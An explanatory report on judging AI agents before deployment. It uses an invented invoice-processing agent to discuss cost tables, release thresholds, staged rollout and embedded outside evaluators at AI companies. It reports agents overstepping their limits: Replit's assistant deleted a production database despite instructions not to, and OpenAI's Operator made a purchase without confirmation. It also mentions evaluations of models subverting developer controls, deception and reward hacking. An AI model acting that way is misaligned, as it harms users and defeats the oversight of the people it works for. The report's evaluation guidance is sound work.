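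The objection about secrecy is stronger, because publishing the tasks risks contamination, and developers can use even a partial release to generate similar training material. ISED therefore recommends holding back part of a test set, though it notes that evaluators still disagree about how much. But the specimen paragraph doesn't reveal any tasks. The vendor can describe how it wrote and checked the suite, publish a few invented examples, and let an outside reviewer read the rest in confidence. An outside body can also hold the data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme in which NIST will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data.

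Some details of the results should also be kept secret because attackers could use them. The eight improper requests that the agent mishandled may include fraudulent emails that would work on any customer using it. ISED advises against publishing details that would serve as instructions for an attacker, and suggests sharing them with the developer or trusted institutions instead. The vendor can publish the score, "12 of 20", and send the emails only to buyers' security teams.

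Few buyers will read a 300-word paragraph for every product on a shortlist, so the vendor can put a short version above the full one. Reuel and colleagues' policy interviewees asked for clear takeaways, and the Evaluation Cards website shows a plain-language summary by default, with the technical details one step away. The vendor's short version might be: "In our own test, the agent passed 164 of 200 tasks (82%). Expert checks suggest that about 75% were really correct. It properly handled only 12 of 20 improper requests." If there is room for only one line, it should include the 75% estimate.

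It is much less certain whether any of this would change what buyers do. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff, whose comments on the cards were generally positive. One said that "it's huge" how much time the cards save. That is evidence that people like having the information in one place, but not that they choose differently because of it. A systematic usability study is still only planned. A fairly simple way to test the effect directly would be to give one group of buyers the bare pass rates of several agents and another group the full reports, then compare which agents each group chooses and how many clerks it keeps.

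## When does a pass rate justify deployment, and who checks it?

A buyer with the vendor's full report still has to decide whether 82% is high enough for the work. An agent that drafts replies for a person to edit can be wrong one time in five and still save time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews their output before it takes effect. They also cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A suite of 200 tasks can't show that an agent meets such a target. Where an error would be catastrophic, the protection has to come from outside the agent, for example from a payment limit it can't override.

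Most office work falls between these extremes. Whether an agent is worth using depends on what its failures cost, how many of them people catch, and what the work costs without an agent.

### The cost of processing 1,000 invoices a day

Suppose an office receives 1,000 invoices a day, in the same mix as the vendor's test suite, and is choosing between two agents that each get 82% right and fail on the other 180. One agent leaves the invoices it can't complete unposted and alerts a clerk. The other completes every invoice and pays the wrong amount on the ones it gets wrong.

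The costs in this example are invented. A clerk's time costs $0.60 a minute, so processing an invoice by hand (six minutes) costs $3.60 and checking one (two minutes) costs $1.20. Either agent costs $0.20 per invoice. Clerks pay the wrong amount on 1% of the invoices they process themselves. When they check the hasty agent's work, they catch 90% of its errors and redo those invoices by hand. An uncaught wrong payment costs $100 on average.

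| Daily cost | No agent | Cautious agent | Hasty agent, no checks | Hasty agent, every invoice checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $0 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Checking its work | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Processing by hand | $3,600 | $648 | $0 | $583 |
| Uncaught errors | $1,000 | $180 | $18,000 | $1,962 |
| Total | $4,600 | $1,028 | $18,200 | $3,945 |

The cautious agent would cut the office's daily cost by 78%. The hasty agent would almost quadruple it if nobody checked the work, and would save only 14% if clerks checked every invoice. The table leaves out delays and the time staff spend on discrepancies that the agents correctly report, so the real savings would be smaller.

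Without checks, the hasty agent saves money only if

failure rate < clerks' error rate + (handling cost saved per invoice / cost of an uncaught error).

The clerks' error rate is 1% and the saving is $3.40 per invoice, so the pass rate that the agent needs depends on how much an error costs:

| Cost of an uncaught error | Pass rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $10 | 65% |
| $100 | 95.6% |
| $1,000 | 98.7% |

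The cautious agent would save money at any pass rate above about 4%, because an invoice it leaves for a clerk adds only $0.20 to what the office would have spent anyway.

The uncertainty in the score matters too. With every invoice checked, the hasty agent costs $3,945 a day if its true pass rate is 82%. If the rate is 76%, the lower end of the vendor's interval, the agent costs about $4,790 a day, which is more than the office pays without an agent.

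Rare failures can cost a lot while barely changing the pass rate. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is a $50,000 fraud, and an agent pays 40% of these, the same share of improper requests that the vendor's agent mishandled. The expected loss is $2,000 a day, almost twice the entire cost of the cautious agent, but these failures lower the pass rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The calculation also counts only the company's own losses. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the money and the company records a saving.

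### Rules for approving a release

A rule that required 80% overall would approve the invoice agent even though it mishandled eight of 20 improper requests. The buyer could instead set a minimum for each category and require the lower end of the 95% interval to reach it:

| Kind of task | Minimum | Measured pass rate | Lower end of interval | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine invoices | 85% | 95% | 90% | Yes |
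| Exceptions | 65% | 70% | 55% | No |
| Requests the agent must refuse | 90% | 60% | 39% | No |
| Tasks with a failing tool | 60% | 50% | 30% | No |

Under these rules, the agent may process only routine invoices. The office could send it invoices from established suppliers whose bank details haven't changed, and leave the rest to clerks. Some exceptions would still reach the agent, so the office would need to consider its results on them too.

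Using the lower end of the interval puts the vendor at a disadvantage when the test is small. The agent's 70% on exceptions is above the minimum, but with only 40 tasks its true rate could easily be below it. Even with no failures, the vendor would need at least 35 tasks to show 90% on refusals and 73 to show 95%.

The rule also rejects some good agents. If the minimum for routine invoices were 90%, an agent with a true pass rate of 95% would satisfy the rule in only 44% of 120-task tests. Using more tasks would make that agent more likely to be accepted without making it easier for worse agents to get through, whereas lowering the minimum would help both.

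Some failures, such as a payment to an unverified bank account, should block a release however high the agent's average scores are. This rule needs a minimum number of test tasks, because otherwise the vendor benefits from testing less. An agent that makes such a payment in 0.5% of relevant tasks has a 90% chance of making none in 20 of them, but only a 22% chance in 300.

The buyer should write down the minimums and vetoes before the test, just as a vendor should fix its category weights in advance. A team that has a launch date and has just seen a score of 82% will find it easy to argue that 80% is enough. It also helps if the person accountable for a wrong payment sets the limits, rather than the team that built the agent.

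Rabanser and colleagues suggest similar minimums, varying by product, for moving an agent from a pilot to full production. A customer-service agent might need a certain level of consistency and predictability, while a coding agent might face stricter rules about destructive operations. They also warn that organisations that treat a good reliability score as sufficient could use it to justify a premature release.

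### Releasing an agent in stages

An agent that meets the rules can start on real work where its mistakes do no harm. In shadow running, the agent processes live invoices in a copy of the ledger while clerks do the actual work, and the office compares the results. Suppose the re-weighted test results predicted 92% for office A, but in shadow running the agent gets 250 of 300 invoices right (83%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The test suite was probably too easy or its grader too lenient, and the office should plan for 83% until it finds the cause.

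In a shadow run, the agent handles the same work as a clerk, but its actions don't take effect. Clerks make mistakes, so somebody has to decide who was right when a clerk and the agent disagree. A shadow run also can't show what happens after the agent acts, such as how a supplier responds to its questions.

In a limited pilot, the agent acts on a small part of the work. The office might start with invoices under $500 from ten suppliers and have a clerk approve each payment. The research firm Forrester recommends testing with volunteers before a full release, but warns that they can be over-eager and unlike the average user. The office would make a similar mistake if it chose the ten suppliers with the tidiest paperwork. If a company can't recruit volunteers, Forrester suggests a canary release, in which a small share of users get the agent first.

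Some companies skip even basic trials. Forrester's analysts report a series of calls from organisations that had launched an agent without testing it. They also mention a Washington State telephone line whose Spanish option spoke English in a Spanish accent, a fault that one test call would have revealed.

If the pilot goes well, the office can reduce human review step by step. An invented schedule might look like this:

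| Invoices | Human review |
|---|---|
| First 200 | A clerk approves every payment |
| 201 to 1,000 | A clerk reviews every payment afterwards |
| After 1,000 | A clerk checks a weekly sample |

The length of each stage limits what the reviewers can learn from it. If clerks found no errors in the first 200 invoices, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.5%. After 1,000 invoices without an error, the limit would be about 0.3%. Both figures assume that the clerks notice every error. From invoice 201 onwards, the company can make a wrong payment before anyone reviews it, which is easier to accept for a $50 bill than for a $50,000 one.

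The office should set an error limit for each step as well as an invoice count, so that the agent can't advance just by processing enough invoices. It also has to decide how many invoices to sample in the last stage. If it processes 5,000 invoices a week and checks a random 300, it will soon notice an error that affects one invoice in 50. An error that affects one in 1,000 produces about five wrong payments a week, and each week's sample has only a 27% chance of including any of them. The office should therefore check every payment that could cause a large loss, such as the first one to a new bank account, and use random sampling for the rest.

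The office should be ready to return to an earlier stage if the error rate rises or the supplier changes the model. A good test suite makes model changes quicker. Anthropic writes that when a stronger model comes out, teams with tests can upgrade within days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

### Do test scores predict results in use?

Anthropic's own experience with its coding agent, Claude Code, shows that a product can get worse without failing its release tests. Over six weeks in March and April, the company made three changes that lowered the quality of the agent's work. Users' complaints brought the problems to light, according to *What Went Wrong with Claude Code?*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's review. (The summary gives the year as 2025, but 2026 is more likely.)

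| Date | Change | Why testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The team lowered the default reasoning effort so that the agent would respond faster | Tests showed only a marginal loss of ability, which the team accepted |
| 26 March | The team meant to clear old reasoning after an idle hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn | The tests didn't simulate long idle periods |
| 16 April | The team added two lines to the agent's instructions asking it to be more concise | A wider test suite showed a 3% drop in coding quality, but the standard release tests didn't include that suite |

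Better tests would have helped with the second and third changes. The tests did show a loss from the first change, but users cared about it more than the team had expected. A loss that is small on average can also be large for people with difficult tasks.

A drop as small as the one in April is hard to detect. If 3% means three percentage points, and the old and new versions get different results on 10% of tasks, the team would need about 860 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 200 tasks, the invoice vendor would usually miss a drop of that size, which would cause 30 more failures a day at 1,000 invoices a day.

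Rabanser and colleagues list three more serious cases, in which products did damage in use after internal assessments had judged them capable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot advised businesses to do illegal things.

These incidents show that a serious failure can follow a good assessment, but not how often, because an agent that performs as well as its tests predicted doesn't make the news. To measure how well scores predict results, researchers would need many agents that have both a pre-release score and carefully checked results from real use. Many teams couldn't supply such a score, since most of the teams studied in depth for *Measuring Agents in Production* had no curated test set. A buyer should treat an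 agent's test score as a forecast with an unknown error until it has been compared with results from the buyer's own shadow run or pilot.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The vendor in the example wrote the tasks, ran the test and paid for it, so a buyer may want someone else to check the result. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside researchers would work inside their companies as "embedded" evaluators. These researchers study risks from the most advanced models, such as whether a model might work against its developers. They don't check whether an agent posts invoices correctly, but the arrangements show what an outsider needs to check a company's claims.

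Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

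OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Of the four assignments, Transluce's is the closest to an audit of a test suite. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

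| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of an employee on a risk team | Selected models, data and records for each assignment |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research may talk freely only with pre-approved staff |
| Independence | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but used free tokens | OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods |
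| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions | OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's first results show how much an outside review depends on what the company redacts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The terms Anthropic announced in October limit redactions to categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model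 architecture.

A British parliamentary committee later asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report because it contained commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as a buyer has to trust an auditor who has seen private test tasks.

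METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is some evidence that METR is willing to contradict its host. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they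 can ask to speak to other employees.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Under one of the terms, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether Apollo Research found nothing or was unable to look.

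### What a buyer of an office agent can ask for

Few buyers could place six researchers inside a supplier's office, and a certificate is a cheaper outside check. Forrester refers its readers to the AIUC-1 standard, which its publisher promotes as the world's first for AI agents. A buyer should find out which version of the agent a certificate covers, who paid the certifier, and whether the certifier ran the agent or only reviewed documents. A supplier with excellent security procedures can still have an agent that misreads invoices. The certificate would also be the same for offices A and B, although the agent should get 92% of the work right at one and 75% at the other.

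A test on the buyer's own work would distinguish the two offices. The buyer could take 200 of last year's invoices for which it knows the correct result, remove the later ledger entries, and have the agent process the invoices without showing the agent's supplier the answers. The buyer's accountants would need a few days to prepare this. The supplier can't tune its agent to invoices it has never seen, and the results reflect the buyer's vendors and policies.

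The buyer can also hire a reviewer to read transcripts from the supplier's test under a confidentiality agreement. Two terms from the AI companies' arrangements would be useful here. The supplier could ask the reviewer to leave out trade secrets but not unfavourable findings, and the reviewer could tell the buyer what the supplier had withheld.

The contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, the harness or the agent's instructions, and to allow the buyer time to repeat its test. The changes to Claude Code show why even a two-line change to the instructions should require notice. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can still test the agent on its own 200 invoices.

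Finally, the buyer can ask the supplier to pay for the agent's uncaught errors. Both suppliers can truthfully advertise 82%, but under the invented costs above, the supplier of the cautious agent would owe nothing, since that agent never pays a wrong amount. The supplier of the hasty agent couldn't afford to accept the clause, because it would owe $1,800 a day even if clerks checked every invoice, and $18,000 a day if they didn't.
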